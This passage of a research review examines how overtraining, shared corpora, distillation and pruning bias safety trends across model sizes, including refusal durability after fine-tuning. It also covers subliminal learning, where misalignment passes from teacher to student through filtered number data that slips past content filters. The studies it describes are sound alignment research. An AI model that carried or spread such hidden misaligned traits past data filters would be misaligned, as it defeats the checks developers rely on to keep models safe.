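The flattening gets stronger with size. By the same constants, the 405B model, trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, is equivalent to about 610B. Between the 70B and the 405B, the slope against nominal size is half the slope at a fixed ratio, because the shared corpus leaves a token penalty that extra parameters can't remove. A steady trend would therefore appear to level off. In *aiXamine*, Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) report diminishing returns from scale in a safety, security and privacy evaluation of more than 120 models. Families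 with a shared corpus could produce some of that pattern even if the underlying trend were steady.

### How far to trust the example

The equivalent sizes depend heavily on the constants in the formula. The table shows the same calculation with the constants that Besiroglu and colleagues refitted and with those that Sardana and colleagues fitted to their own 47 runs.

| Source of constants | Equivalent of the 8B | Equivalent of the 70B | Slope against nominal size, relative to a fixed ratio |
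|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, as published | 60B | 255B | 0.67 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 33B | 175B | 0.77 |
| Sardana and colleagues | 29B | 145B | 0.75 |

The 8B model's equivalent size varies by a factor of two, but the relative slope stays between two thirds and just over three quarters. This suggests that a shared corpus removes a quarter to a third of a loss-driven trend between 8B and 70B. The equivalent sizes are too uncertain to plot as corrected points.

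All three rows extrapolate well beyond the data. The 15 trillion tokens are 30 times the most Hoffmann and colleagues used in any run. Kricheli and colleagues count at most 341 tokens per parameter in the 2022 runs, compared with 1,875 for Llama 3.1 8B. Sardana and colleagues reached 10,000, but only with a 150-million-parameter model, and none of their fitted curves matched its long runs well.

Agreement among fits is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the fitting procedure is unreliable. Mlodozeniec and Frei computed the best achievable fit for each of their four sets of runs, and the standard method missed it by 2 to 180 per cent on the fitting criterion. On one of those sets, Meta's for Llama 3, a search from 32 starting points found a better fit than a search from 3,125.

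Gadre and colleagues tested whether loss remains predictable under overtraining. They trained 104 models of 0.011B to 6.9B parameters on three web datasets, at ratios from 5 to 640 tokens per parameter. For each ratio, they plotted the part of the loss that training can remove against training compute, on logarithmic axes. The lines were nearly parallel, so a higher ratio shifted the line without changing its slope much. A family trained at one ratio follows a single line as its members grow, but a family trained on a shared corpus moves from one line to another because its ratio falls with size. This is the same bias in terms of loss.

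They then fitted a formula to five small runs, none above 0.411B parameters, and used it to predict the losses of a 1.4B model trained on 900 billion tokens (about 640 per parameter) and a 6.9B model trained on 138 billion (20 per parameter). Both predictions were within 0.7 per cent of the measured loss, and the five small runs together used about 1/300 of the compute of the 1.4B run. This is good evidence that overtraining changes loss in a regular way. But loss differences within a family are small. In the worked example, the 8B and 70B differ by about 5 per cent in total loss, so an error of 0.7 per cent would be about a seventh of the gap.

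Gadre and colleagues predicted average test scores accurately but scores on single tests poorly. They predicted the average error rate over 17 benchmarks to within 0.05 per cent for the 6.9B model trained on RedPajama, one of the three datasets, and to within 3.6 per cent for the 1.4B model. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, their prediction for the 6.9B model was off by 26 to 82 per cent, depending on the training data. A safety evaluation is usually more like a single benchmark than an average of 17, so even an accurate loss estimate may give a poor estimate of the behaviour.

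The formula also did not fit runs at 5 tokens per parameter, and it often predicted loss on code badly for models trained on filtered English web text. Gadre and colleagues did not study post-training, and they list its interaction with overtraining as an open question. They also describe Llama 3 8B as an outlier beyond the range they tested.

### A worked example with distillation

Distillation can distort a size trend even when every model has the same number of tokens per parameter. Suppose that three models of 2B, 9B and 27B would score 10, 25 and 40 per cent on some behaviour if the developer trained each from scratch. If the developer instead distils the two smaller models from the 27B, and each moves halfway to the teacher's score, the 2B scores 25 per cent and the 9B scores 32.5, while the 27B stays at 40.

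| Training | 2B | 9B | 27B | Slope per tenfold increase in size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All from scratch | 10% | 25% | 40% | 26 points |
| 2B and 9B distilled from the 27B | 25% | 32.5% | 40% | 13 points |
| 2B and 9B distilled from an outside model that scores 80% | 45% | 52.5% | 40% | −3.5 points |

The slope halves because every student covers half of its distance to the teacher. If each student covers a fraction λ of that distance, the slope is multiplied by 1 − λ, so the trend flattens but keeps its direction. The same holds when every model in the family, including the largest, learns from one outside teacher, as in Ministral 3, provided that λ is the same for all of them.

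The trend can reverse, as in the last row. Only the two smaller models there are distilled from an outside model, which shows more of the behaviour than the 27B, the family's largest member. Both students score higher than the 27B, so the behaviour would appear to weaken with size on a chart of the three scores.

The halfway figure is invented, and a real λ may differ between behaviours and between students of different sizes. The teacher's size is also an unreliable guide to its influence. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) reports that the student's loss depends on the teacher's loss, not directly on its parameter count. A large teacher that was trained too briefly could therefore be a worse teacher than a smaller, better trained one.

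Distillation does not always make a student model more like its teacher. Deniz and colleagues compared models built on the same base architecture and found that one kind of distillation cut a robustness score from 56.9 to 2.6. That method trained the student only on prepared outputs, with no later stage to correct the student's own outputs. If a developer used it only for the smaller models in a family, robustness would seem to improve steeply with size.

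### Why regression does not remove the bias

A researcher who knows the token counts could include both ln N and ln(D/N) in a regression, but most published comparisons have too few models for this. Canale surveyed safety trends and found that most rest on two to five model sizes within one family.

With three members, a regression with two explanatory variables has three unknowns (a, b and c) and three data points. It fits any three scores perfectly, so there is no leftover error to show whether the model is right. The estimates are also very unstable. If the three Gemma 2 models, with their published sizes and token counts, scored 10, 25 and 40 per cent, the exact solution would be b = 12.2 and c = −3.1. If the 9B scored 30 instead of 25, c would be 10.2, and if it scored 20, c would be −16.3. With 100 test prompts, a score of 25 per cent has a standard error of about 4.3 points, so chance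 alone could easily shift the 9B's score by nearly 5 points. Adding a variable for distillation would create a fourth unknown, and the regression would have no unique solution.

Adding model sizes would help separate b from c in a family like Gemma 2, but not in a family trained on a shared corpus, because ln(D/N) is then an exact linear function of ln N.

Another common remedy is to pool several families and give each its own intercept, which statisticians call a family fixed effect. The regression then compares each model only with others in its family. This removes the effect of anything all members share, such as the developer's general approach to data or a common tokenizer. It can't remove the effects of differences within a family, such as those in tokens per parameter or distillation.

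*Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) studies how low-precision storage damages small models' knowledge of rare words. It first correlated damage with size across families, but it acknowledges that differences in training data and instruction tuning confounded the result. It therefore compared sizes within six families, and in five of them the larger model had less damage. The paper describes its comparison of three Ministral 3 models as "changing just the parameter size", but Mistral pruned the two smaller ones from larger members of the family. Two of the other families, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 2, also include distilled models. The paper does concede that the training data and compute for each size can't be observed from the released models.

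Agreement across five families would be stronger evidence if their hidden differences biased the trend in different directions. Developers tend to overtrain their small models for the same commercial reason, so the bias often has the same sign. Pooling a hundred families with shared corpora would give a very precise estimate of b − c, but its narrow margin of error would not apply to b.

Comparing families with different training patterns could in principle separate b from c. Gemma 2's slope is b − 0.19c and Qwen2's is b − 1.08c, so subtracting Qwen2's slope from Gemma 2's leaves 0.89c if both coefficients are the same in the two families. But only Gemma 2 has members distilled in pretraining, so the result would also include the effects of distillation and of every difference in data and post-training that changes with size.

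## What very long pretraining does to later safety training

A researcher can measure only b − c, the combined effect of size and training length, from a family of models trained on one shared corpus. Following one model through pretraining isolates c, because the model's size never changes. Some developers publish checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at intervals during pretraining. A researcher can give several checkpoints the same post-training and the same tests, so that the main difference between them is the number of tokens they were trained on.

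Much of this research uses OLMo, a series of models from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, which publishes its training data and checkpoints along with the finished models. Benchmark scores of the raw checkpoints keep rising through trillions of tokens of pretraining. Longer pretraining also affects how well a model tolerates later changes to its parameters, including those made by post-training.

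### The OLMo-1B comparison

In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned six checkpoints of OLMo-1B, pretrained on 41 billion to 3.1 trillion tokens, in three ways. The first used the preferred answers from Anthropic-HH, 180,000 conversations that people had rated for helpfulness and harmlessness. The second used 200,000 examples from TULU, a general mixture of instructions. The third, LLaVA, connects a language model to an image model and trains it to answer questions about pictures. For each checkpoint, they tried several learning rates and kept the one that scored best on the target task.

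The checkpoint pretrained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion before fine-tuning, but worse after fine-tuning on Anthropic-HH. It then scored up to 3 per cent lower on AlpacaEval, where a judge model compares answers with those of a reference model, and about 2 per cent lower on ARC, a set of school science questions. This put it at about the level of the checkpoint with 1.5 trillion tokens. After fine-tuning with LLaVA, scores on picture questions kept improving with longer pretraining, but some general skills, such as physical common sense, got worse.

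Springer and colleagues use the term "catastrophic overtraining" for cases where pretraining a model beyond some number of tokens lowers its performance after later modification. They call the point where the decline begins the inflection point, which for OLMo-1B was about 2.5 trillion tokens with both instruction datasets.

No such decline appeared in 7B models trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. However, OLMo-1B reached its inflection point at about 2,500 tokens per parameter, going by its nominal size, and a 7B model trained on 3 trillion tokens has only about 430. It would need 17.5 trillion tokens to reach the same ratio, so larger models may be immune or may just not have been trained for long enough. If the ratio is what matters, Qwen2's 0.5B and 1.5B models are past the threshold and Llama 3.1 8B, at 1,875, is a little below it.

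None of these tests measured safety. Anthropic-HH includes answers that people chose for their harmlessness, but Springer and colleagues scored the fine-tuned models on answer quality and general ability, not on whether they refused harmful requests.

### Why longer pretraining makes parameters more fragile

Later public checkpoints have seen more tokens, but developers have usually also lowered the learning rate by then, which confounds comparisons with earlier checkpoints. To remove this confounder, Springer and colleagues trained their own models of 15, 30 and 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens of web text, and lowered the learning rate to zero at the end of every run. For the 30M models, this came to between about 130 and more than 4,000 tokens per parameter.

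In the simplest experiment, they added random noise to the finished parameters and measured how much worse the models became at predicting web text. The same amount of noise did more damage to models with longer pretraining, a pattern they call progressive sensitivity. Pretraining also improves the model before noise is added, so performance after the noise at first got better with more tokens, then got worse once the damage grew faster than the model improved. With more noise, this turning point came at fewer tokens.

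Fine-tuning had a similar effect. The team fine-tuned the models on ten datasets, including mathematics, code and sentiment classification. At a fixed learning rate, fine-tuning moved the parameters by about the same distance regardless of how long pretraining lasted, but it damaged the longer-trained models' ability to predict web text more. Choosing the best learning rate for each model removed the problem on some datasets but not all. A smaller learning rate preserves more of what the model learned in pretraining but can prevent it from learning the new task well.

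Their theory explains the pattern in a much simpler system, a two-layer linear network. During pretraining, this network learns features one at a time, from strongest to weakest. Learning the nth feature, which has strength σₙ, lowers the pretraining loss by σₙ². But with random noise of variance γ² in a network of width d, learning that feature also raises the loss by about 2dγ²σₙ. Once σₙ falls below 2dγ², learning another feature increases the noisy network's loss overall.

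A similar argument applies to fine-tuning. Suppose the new task needs the feature to have strength τₙ instead of σₙ. If the network never learned the feature in pretraining, fine-tuning leaves it at zero, and it contributes σₙ² to the pretraining loss. If the network did learn it, fine-tuning moves it to τₙ, and it contributes (τₙ − σₙ)². The second contribution is larger when τₙ is more than twice σₙ, so extra pretraining hurts when the new task differs enough from the old one. Penalising movement away from the pretrained parameters delays the inflection point but leaves a higher loss on the new task.

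The theory covers how a network forgets what it learned in pretraining. It has no term for how firmly a network retains a behaviour learned in fine-tuning. Large language models are also far from linear.

A related explanation uses sharpness, which is how steeply the loss rises as the parameters move away from their trained values. Sharpness tends to increase during training. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (2026) reports the first evidence of this increase at 7B parameters, so larger models may share at least part of the mechanism. Springer and colleagues found that sharpness predicted the damage from very small parameter changes but greatly underestimated the damage from changes as large as those made by fine-tuning.

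### Replications and objections

*Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) repeated the test with OLMo-1B checkpoints on Anthropic-HH and TULU. Ordinary fine-tuning again gave worse results as pretraining got longer. Gradually changing from the pretraining objective to the instruction-tuning objective improved the results, as did mixing some pretraining text into fine-tuning. The decline therefore depends partly on how the developer moves from pretraining to fine-tuning. The replication is narrow because it uses the same model as the original.

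*(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) attributes much of the effect to lowering the learning rate during pretraining, which increases sharpness and so causes more forgetting in fine-tuning. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) tests related remedies, including higher peak learning rates, in 60M-parameter models trained on 192 billion tokens. If this explanation is right, two models with the same number of tokens per parameter could respond differently to post-training. The final learning rate can't be the whole explanation, though, because it was zero in all of Springer and colleagues' controlled runs, and the longer runs were still more fragile.

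Every checkpoint study is also open to the objection that a checkpoint may differ from a model trained in full on the same number of tokens. *EvoLM* (2025) compared models trained in full on 20 or 40 billion tokens with checkpoints taken at the same points in a 160-billion-token run. The checkpoints did consistently worse on general tasks and mathematical reasoning. If the same is true of OLMo-1B, a model planned from the start for 2.3 trillion tokens might have beaten the 3-trillion-token version by more than the 2.3-trillion-token checkpoint did. But a planned run would also have ended at a lower learning rate, which might have made the model more fragile. It's not clear which effect would be larger.

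*Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) found a milder effect. After fine-tuning on Anthropic-HH, later checkpoints were about as good at chat as the final one. Loss on Anthropic-HH kept falling with longer pretraining, while loss on a different chat dataset levelled off or rose slightly. The choice of fine-tuning dataset also mattered more for checkpoints with longer pretraining. A heavily overtrained small model might therefore depend more than larger models in the same family on which safety examples the developer used.

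Long pretraining may also cause loss of plasticity, a decline in a network's ability to learn new things. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) fits a power law to the number of tokens a model can process before this begins, which grows with model size, but less than proportionally. If all the models in a family train on the same corpus, the smallest would therefore reach that point first. If they train on a fixed number of tokens per parameter, a large enough model would reach it before the small ones. The paper claims only tentatively that standard language models will eventually be affected.

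### From fine-tuning to safety

Developers teach refusal and honesty largely by fine-tuning, so the findings above might apply to safety training, though this is an inference. Safety training might do more damage to an overtrained model's general abilities, the model might learn the safety behaviour less well, or it might learn the behaviour but lose it more easily in later training. Springer and colleagues' mechanism is most relevant to the loss of general abilities, and the lower AlpacaEval scores of their overtrained models are some evidence that such models learn new behaviour less well. Neither result is evidence about whether a safety behaviour lasts through later training.

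Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, came closest to testing that directly. They took checkpoints of TinyLlama, a 1.1B model, at 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens and fine-tuned each on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. The answers came from BeaverTails, a dataset of safe and unsafe answers to sensitive questions. A separate model scored the safety of the results. The checkpoints with longer pretraining lost their safety faster at first, then more slowly. The same happened when they trained the checkpoints to write positive film reviews and then negative ones.

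Ji and colleagues explain this by treating training as data compression. A model divides its limited capacity among the datasets it has learned from, and further training disturbs its fit to each dataset in inverse proportion to the dataset's size. Safety datasets are tiny compared with pretraining corpora, so safety behaviour suffers most, and the model moves back towards what it learned in pretraining. In this account, the important quantity is the ratio of pretraining tokens to safety data. Models in a family trained on the same corpus and safety data would all have the same ratio, even though their tokens per parameter would differ widely.

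The result supports the inference only weakly. The longest pretraining was just 1.5 times the shortest, the team reports the outcome as curves without exact figures, and the checkpoints probably also differed in learning rate. A better-trained model might also learn faster from any examples, including unsafe ones. In that case, it would lose its safety faster because it learns quickly, not because its safety training was fragile.

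### Refusal after 49 billion and 4 trillion tokens

A more recent experiment points the other way. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) took checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B at 49 billion, 504 billion and 4 trillion tokens and trained each on another 500 million tokens of a chosen kind of text. They then gave all of them the same post-training in two stages. The first was supervised fine-tuning on 100,000 examples that included refusals. The second was direct preference optimisation (DPO) on 60,000 pairs of better and worse answers. The pairs rewarded helpfulness, not refusal, so the models lost some of their refusal behaviour as a side effect.

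With ordinary web text as the additional pretraining, the 49-billion-token model refused an average of 89.5 per cent of harmful requests across three test sets after supervised fine-tuning, and that rate fell by 32.2 points during DPO. Lu and colleagues report the 4-trillion-token model's refusal rates after DPO but not before it. Its rates before DPO can't have exceeded 100 per cent, so the rates after DPO put an upper limit on how far they fell.

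| Test set of harmful requests | Refusal lost in DPO by the 49-billion-token model | Refusal after DPO, 4-trillion-token model | Most that the 4-trillion-token model could have lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 11.7 points | 99.7% | 0.3 points |
| BeaverTails | 33.0 points | 70.9% | 29.1 points |
| XSTest-unsafe | 51.9 points | 84.7% | 15.3 points |
| Average | 32.2 points | 85.1% | 14.9 points |

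The model trained on 4 trillion tokens, about 4,000 per parameter by nominal size, therefore lost less than half as much refusal on average as the model trained on 49 billion, about 49 per parameter. Lu and colleagues were studying something else and don't draw this conclusion. The difference on BeaverTails is small, and the two models may not have been tested on identical prompts, because the team removed some overlapping prompts from the 49-billion-token results.

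The comparison also can't rule out that refusal became less durable late in pretraining. The 49-billion-token model was so weak that after post-training it scored about 25 per cent on MMLU, which is what random guessing would give. Refusal could have become more durable for the first 2 trillion tokens and then less durable, much as OLMo-1B's general scores rose and then fell, and still have ended far more durable than it started. That could also reconcile this result with Ji and colleagues' findings, which cover only 2 to 3 trillion tokens. Ji and colleagues also ran a different kind of test, in which they deliberately trained their models on unsafe answers.

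A model can have a high refusal rate without being good at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Lu and colleagues found that one of their 49-billion-token models kept more of its refusals but also refused more harmless requests. They don't report a comparable test of harmless requests for the 4-trillion-token model.

### The last text a model reads

Lu and colleagues mainly tested whether the last text in pretraining affects post-training. In one version, they replaced the 500 million tokens of web text with text about safety, containing harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers and critiques of them. After supervised fine-tuning, this model's refusal rate was slightly lower than that of the web-text model (88.2 against 89.5 per cent). But during DPO its refusal rate fell by 24.0 points, compared with 32.2 for the web-text model. The same pattern appeared in Pythia-1B, an open model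 from another developer, and when the team replaced DPO with reinforcement learning on arithmetic problems.

Order also mattered, as a model that read the safety text after a set of filtered web text lost about 21 points of refusal in DPO, while a model that read them in the opposite order lost about 36. The safety text's benefit shrank as pretraining got longer, from 9.1 points of refusal saved at 49 billion tokens to about 3 at 504 billion and only 0.5 at 4 trillion. The benefit also almost disappeared when the team kept the starting point at 49 billion tokens but cut the safety text to 5 million tokens, which suggests that the safety text's share of pretraining matters more than its absolute amount.

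This could affect comparisons within a model family. Gemma 2's 27B model was trained on 6.5 times as many tokens as its 2B. If a developer ended both runs with the same amount of safety-related text, that text would make up a 6.5 times larger share of the 2B's pretraining. The 2B might then keep more of its refusal behaviour through post-training, for a reason unrelated to its size. Google has not said it did this. A test after supervised fine-tuning alone could miss such a difference, because the models in Lu and colleagues' experiment looked almost the same at that stage.

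### Recognising harm and refusing it

Long pretraining also changes how well a model internally distinguishes harmful from harmless text. *Efficient LLM Moderation with Multi-Layer Latent Prototypes* (2025) built a classifier that detects harmful content from a model's internal activations and applied it to checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B. Its F1 score, which combines the share of harmful content it catches with the share of its flags that are correct, rose from 50.1 at 1 billion tokens to 76.9 at 210 billion. Over the next 4.8 trillion tokens, it rose only to 80.0. Post-training raised it to 90.2.

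Most of the improvement from pretraining therefore came before the model was heavily overtrained. At 210 billion tokens, a 7B model has trained on about 30 tokens per parameter, not far from the compute-optimal ratio. But the test measured only what the model represents internally, and a model can represent a request as harmful and still comply with it.

Post-training can change behaviour far more than these later pretraining gains. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) tested twelve published checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B from different stages of training. On SORRY-Bench, a set of harmful requests, the raw model gave unsafe answers 39.0 per cent of the time. After supervised fine-tuning, the rate fell to 3.0 per cent in the standard instruction-following version and 8.9 per cent in the version trained to reason at length. DPO raised the rate in both, in line with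 the loss of refusal that Lu and colleagues measured. These versions share their size and pretraining, so differences in post-training within a model family could produce a safety trend of several points that is unrelated to size or pretraining tokens.

Results on refusal and harm detection also can't substitute for results on truthfulness, bias, toxicity or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Models can learn popular falsehoods and stereotypes from pretraining text, so longer pretraining might change those behaviours before safety training begins.

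### What this means for a size trend

How a shared corpus distorts a safety trend depends on whether long pretraining makes refusal more or less durable. In the invented example of the 8B and 70B models, b − c was −4.6 points. If long pretraining makes refusal less durable, c is positive. With c at 2 points, the effect of size at equal tokens per parameter would be −2.6 points, and the published trend would overstate how much size improves safety. If long pretraining makes refusal more durable, as the 4-trillion-token OLMo result suggests, c is negative. With c at −2 points, the effect of size would be −6.6 points, and the published trend would understate that improvement.

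Ji and colleagues also report that safety training wore off faster in larger Qwen models (0.5B, 4B and 7B). Their TinyLlama result implies that longer pretraining has the same effect. If the smaller Qwen models were trained on more tokens per parameter, as in later Qwen families, the comparison understates the effect of size.

Such corrections assume that c is the same at every model size. Springer and colleagues' results give a reason to doubt this, because the decline they found in a 1B model did not appear in 7B models trained on the same number of tokens. A value of c measured on a 1B model may therefore be wrong for a 70B model, and checkpoint studies have so far mostly used models with 7B parameters or fewer.

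## What a small model takes over from a larger one

The checkpoint studies each follow a single model, but distillation and pruning involve two, so a small model's behaviour also depends on the larger one's. The larger model can influence the smaller one during pretraining, through its output probabilities or weights, and during post-training, through its answers and its ratings of other answers. Developers usually report how much skill the smaller model gains in each of these ways, but they publish far less about the effects on refusal, honesty or bias.

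### Matching the teacher's probabilities

In ordinary pretraining, the model learns to predict the one token that came next in the text. The *Gemma 2* report gives a different loss for the 2B and 9B models. At each position it is

−Σₓ P_T(x | c) log P_S(x | c)

P_T(x | c) is the teacher's probability for token x after context c, P_S(x | c) is the student's, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens. A web page containing "The capital of Australia is" gives the student only the one token that comes next, while a teacher might give it a probability of 90 per cent for Canberra, 6 per cent for Sydney and tiny amounts for everything else (these figures are invented). The student therefore learns how confident to be and which wrong answers are plausible, which it couldn't learn from a single line of text.

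This loss equals the teacher's entropy, which the student can't change, plus the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between the two sets of probabilities that is zero only when they agree. The student is therefore trained to match the teacher's probabilities, and the text only supplies the contexts. If the teacher makes a stereotype or a popular falsehood more likely than it is in the text, the student lowers its loss by doing the same.

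Google said it used distillation to imitate the effect of training on more tokens than it had available, so distillation was partly a substitute for even longer training. In the 2B test, distilling from a 7B teacher raised the benchmark average by 7.4 points. The team also trained smaller models with and without the same teacher and compared their perplexity, the exponential of the loss, where lower is better. Distillation lowered perplexity from 23 to 21 at 200 million parameters, from 19 to 17 at 400 million and from 17 to 15 at 1 billion. The distilled 400M model therefore matched the 1B model trained from scratch, which is 2.5 times its size.

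Distillation did not flatten the trend in loss across those three sizes. Measured in log perplexity, the gains are about 0.09, 0.11 and 0.13, which would make the trend slightly steeper, but Google rounded the perplexities to whole numbers, and rounding alone could explain the differences. In the invented example every student moved halfway to its teacher, but here the students did not close a constant fraction of the gap in loss.

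In the released family, only the 2B and 9B were pretrained with a teacher, so any distortion should appear between the 9B and the 27B. The three pretrained models average 50.0, 70.2 and 74.4 on eight benchmarks. The average rises by about 16 points per unit of ln N from the 2B to the 9B, and by about 4 from the 9B to the 27B. Distillation could explain some of that flattening, but so could the benchmarks' ceilings and the token counts, since the 9B was trained on four times as much text as the 2B and the 27B on only 1.6 times as much as the 9B.

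### What the student's loss depends on

*Distillation Scaling Laws*, by researchers at Apple and Oxford, measures how a teacher affects a student's loss. The researchers trained students and teachers of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens, and trained the students only to match the teacher's probabilities. In one set of runs, they fixed the teachers and varied the students' sizes and token counts, and in another, they fixed the students and varied the teachers' sizes and token counts at equal compute. They found that they could predict a student's loss from its size, the number of tokens it trained on, and the teacher's loss.

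Improving the teacher helps the student only up to a point. As the teacher's loss falls, the student's loss falls at first, then levels off and eventually rises. This is called the capacity gap. A stronger teacher's probabilities are harder for the student to match, and beyond some point this outweighs the teacher's higher quality. Google's 2B test used a teacher 3.5 times the student's size. If the 27B taught the released 2B, as outsiders assume, the teacher was about ten times the student's size, and the gain may have differed from the gain in the test.

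The team also found that, with enough data or compute, ordinary pretraining reaches a loss at least as low as distillation does. Distillation is more efficient only below a compute threshold that rises with the student's size, and only if the teacher already exists or will have other uses. A developer with a finished flagship meets the second condition, which helps explain why the smaller models in a family are the ones trained by distillation. It is less certain that Gemma 2 meets the first. Google measured the 7.4-point gain at 500 billion training tokens but trained the released 2B model on 2 trillion, so the released model may have gained less.

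The law predicts only loss on English web text. It would predict the same student loss for two teachers with the same loss, even if one teacher refused harmful requests and the other didn't. Researchers therefore can't tell from a teacher's loss or size which behaviour its student will take over.

### Keeping some of the larger model's weights

A pruned model already resembles the larger one before distillation, because its remaining parameters keep their values. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers with an internal width of 4,096. Llama 3.2 3B has 28 layers of width 3,072, and the 1B has 16 layers of width 2,048. If Meta cut both from the 8B, the 3B kept about 40 per cent of the parameters and the 1B about 15 per cent.

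Pruning damages behaviours that rely on the deleted units, but behaviours that rely on the remaining units can persist. The student then uses its teachers' probabilities to relearn what was damaged, and this training also moves it back towards the larger models. Meta trained the two pruned models on up to 9 trillion further tokens, which gave their weights a long time to move from where they started. It is not known how much of the 8B's original behaviour remains in them. A resemblance between the 1B and the 8B could come from the inherited weights, the distillation or similar post-training.

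### Post-training with a larger model

In post-training, larger models wrote most of Gemma 2's sample answers and scored the answers that the student wrote. Google also ran distillation on the student's own outputs. The student writes an answer, the teacher gives its probabilities at each token, and the student is trained to bring its own probabilities closer to them. This corrects the mistakes the student makes, which prepared answers can't do. In Deniz and colleagues' comparison, the kind of distillation that sharply cut a robustness score did not include this stage.

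The reward model gives the student only one score per answer, with no text or token probabilities. The student generates the answers itself, but the larger model's scores determine which ones it learns to repeat. If Google made the reward model about ten times the student's size throughout the family, the 27B was trained with a much larger reward model than the 2B, and the reward model's quality is then another variable that changes with size.

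Google removed the teacher's unsafe or toxic answers, as well as answers in which a model misidentified itself. It also included examples of hedging and refusal, which improved factual accuracy.

Qwen3's developer used distillation in post-training for five dense models, from 0.6B to 14B, and for a 30B mixture-of-experts model. Qwen3's 14B and 32B dense models therefore learned their assistant behaviour in different ways. Gemma 2's report describes teacher-written answers without limiting them to certain sizes, and the clearest difference between the Gemma 2 sizes is in pretraining. The difference in Qwen3 could matter more for a trend in safety across model sizes, though this is an inference from how the models were made.

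### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Filtering a teacher's answers may not be enough, because a student can sometimes learn more from them than they plainly express. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, published in *Nature*, and called the effect subliminal learning.

The researchers give a teacher model a trait, such as a fondness for owls, through its instructions or by fine-tuning. The teacher then writes something unrelated, typically continuations of number sequences, and a filter removes anything malformed or connected to the trait. The researchers fine-tune a student model on the remaining numbers, ask it about its favourite animal, and compare its answers with those of a control student trained on numbers from a teacher without the trait. According to Particle.news' *Nature Study Finds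 ‘Subliminal Learning’ Lets LLMs Inherit Hidden Traits*, the students named owls more than 60 per cent of the time, against about 12 per cent in the comparison group.

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) reported in *Subliminal Learning*, an earlier account of the work, that the effect can also transmit misalignment, a broad tendency towards harmful behaviour. In *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) found that after ordinary fine-tuning on number sequences from a misaligned teacher, 29.55 per cent of the student's answers were malicious. A penalty that stopped the student from drifting in the direction of the trait cut this to 6.45 per cent. Nature Asia's summary of the *Nature* paper includes the caveats that the mechanism is unclear and that favourite animals and trees are simple traits.

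The effect is strongest when teacher and student start from the same model, and a short calculation shows why. Let θ₀ be the shared starting parameters and θ₀ + δ the teacher's parameters after it acquires the trait. If δ is small, the teacher's output on any input differs from the starting model's by about Jδ, where J holds the derivatives of the output with respect to the parameters. A student at θ₀ that takes one gradient step of size η to reduce the squared difference moves by ηJᵀJδ. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

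δ · (ηJᵀJδ) = η|Jδ|²

which can't be negative. The student moves towards the teacher, or at worst makes no progress in that direction, whether the input is about owls or about numbers. A student with different starting parameters has a different J, and δ no longer describes a direction that means anything in its parameters, so the guarantee disappears. This is a simplified form of the argument. Real fine-tuning takes many steps and uses sampled text, which carries less information than the full output.

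Liu and colleagues describe the same process in terms of data. They define a preference gap as how much more probable a response is when the model has biased instructions rather than neutral ones. This gap is never negative when averaged over the biased teacher's responses. But the student learns from the gap only if its own probabilities reflect it, and each example contributes very little. Across four settings, the gap's correlation with the effect of a single training step was between 0.05 and 0.27, while its correlation with the drift accumulated over 200 steps was between 0.77 and 0.85.

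### Replications in 2026

van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the number experiment with students that shared their teacher's base model. They confirmed the effect in Qwen2.5-7B, found a weaker one in Gemma 3 4B, and found almost none in Ministral 8B. It was also uneven within a model. One Qwen student named Donald Trump as its favourite politician in about 78 per cent of answers, against 0.06 per cent for its control, but the same procedure made Qwen less likely to name dogs, tigers and elephants. So even a shared starting model doesn't guarantee that a trait passes on.

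A student model that doesn't show a trait may still have been trained on data that contains it. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, searched for the instruction that makes a set of number sequences most probable, which in theory is the instruction the teacher had. In 18 of 20 attempts on Qwen data, the recovered text named the teacher's favourite animal. The method also recovered the trait from data that had no visible effect on the student. Two changes to the student's training, adding meaningless tokens to its instructions and fine-tuning only its embedding table, brought out the effect in models that had shown none. The almost complete failure in Ministral may therefore depend on how the student was trained.

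Another dispute concerns LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves memory and compute by training small added matrices instead of the original parameters. Most of these experiments use it, and the title of *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the whole effect to it. But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) reports transfer in a 160M model after fine-tuning every parameter with plain gradient descent. LoRA is therefore not necessary for transfer, at least in a small model.

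### Transfer between different models

Gemma 2's students did not start from their teacher's weights, so the relevant experiments for that family are those in which teacher and student are different models. Their results conflict. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) trained OLMo students on numbers from a Qwen teacher, and Qwen students on numbers from an OLMo teacher, for three animals. The rate at which students named the teacher's preferred animal fell in four of the six cases, and the largest rise was 1.3 points, for dogs. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) trained a Qwen student and a Llama student on a million number sequences written by a cat-loving Qwen teacher. The Qwen student then named cats in 57 to 80 per cent of its answers. The Llama student named them in a few per cent, up from none in 1,000 answers before training.

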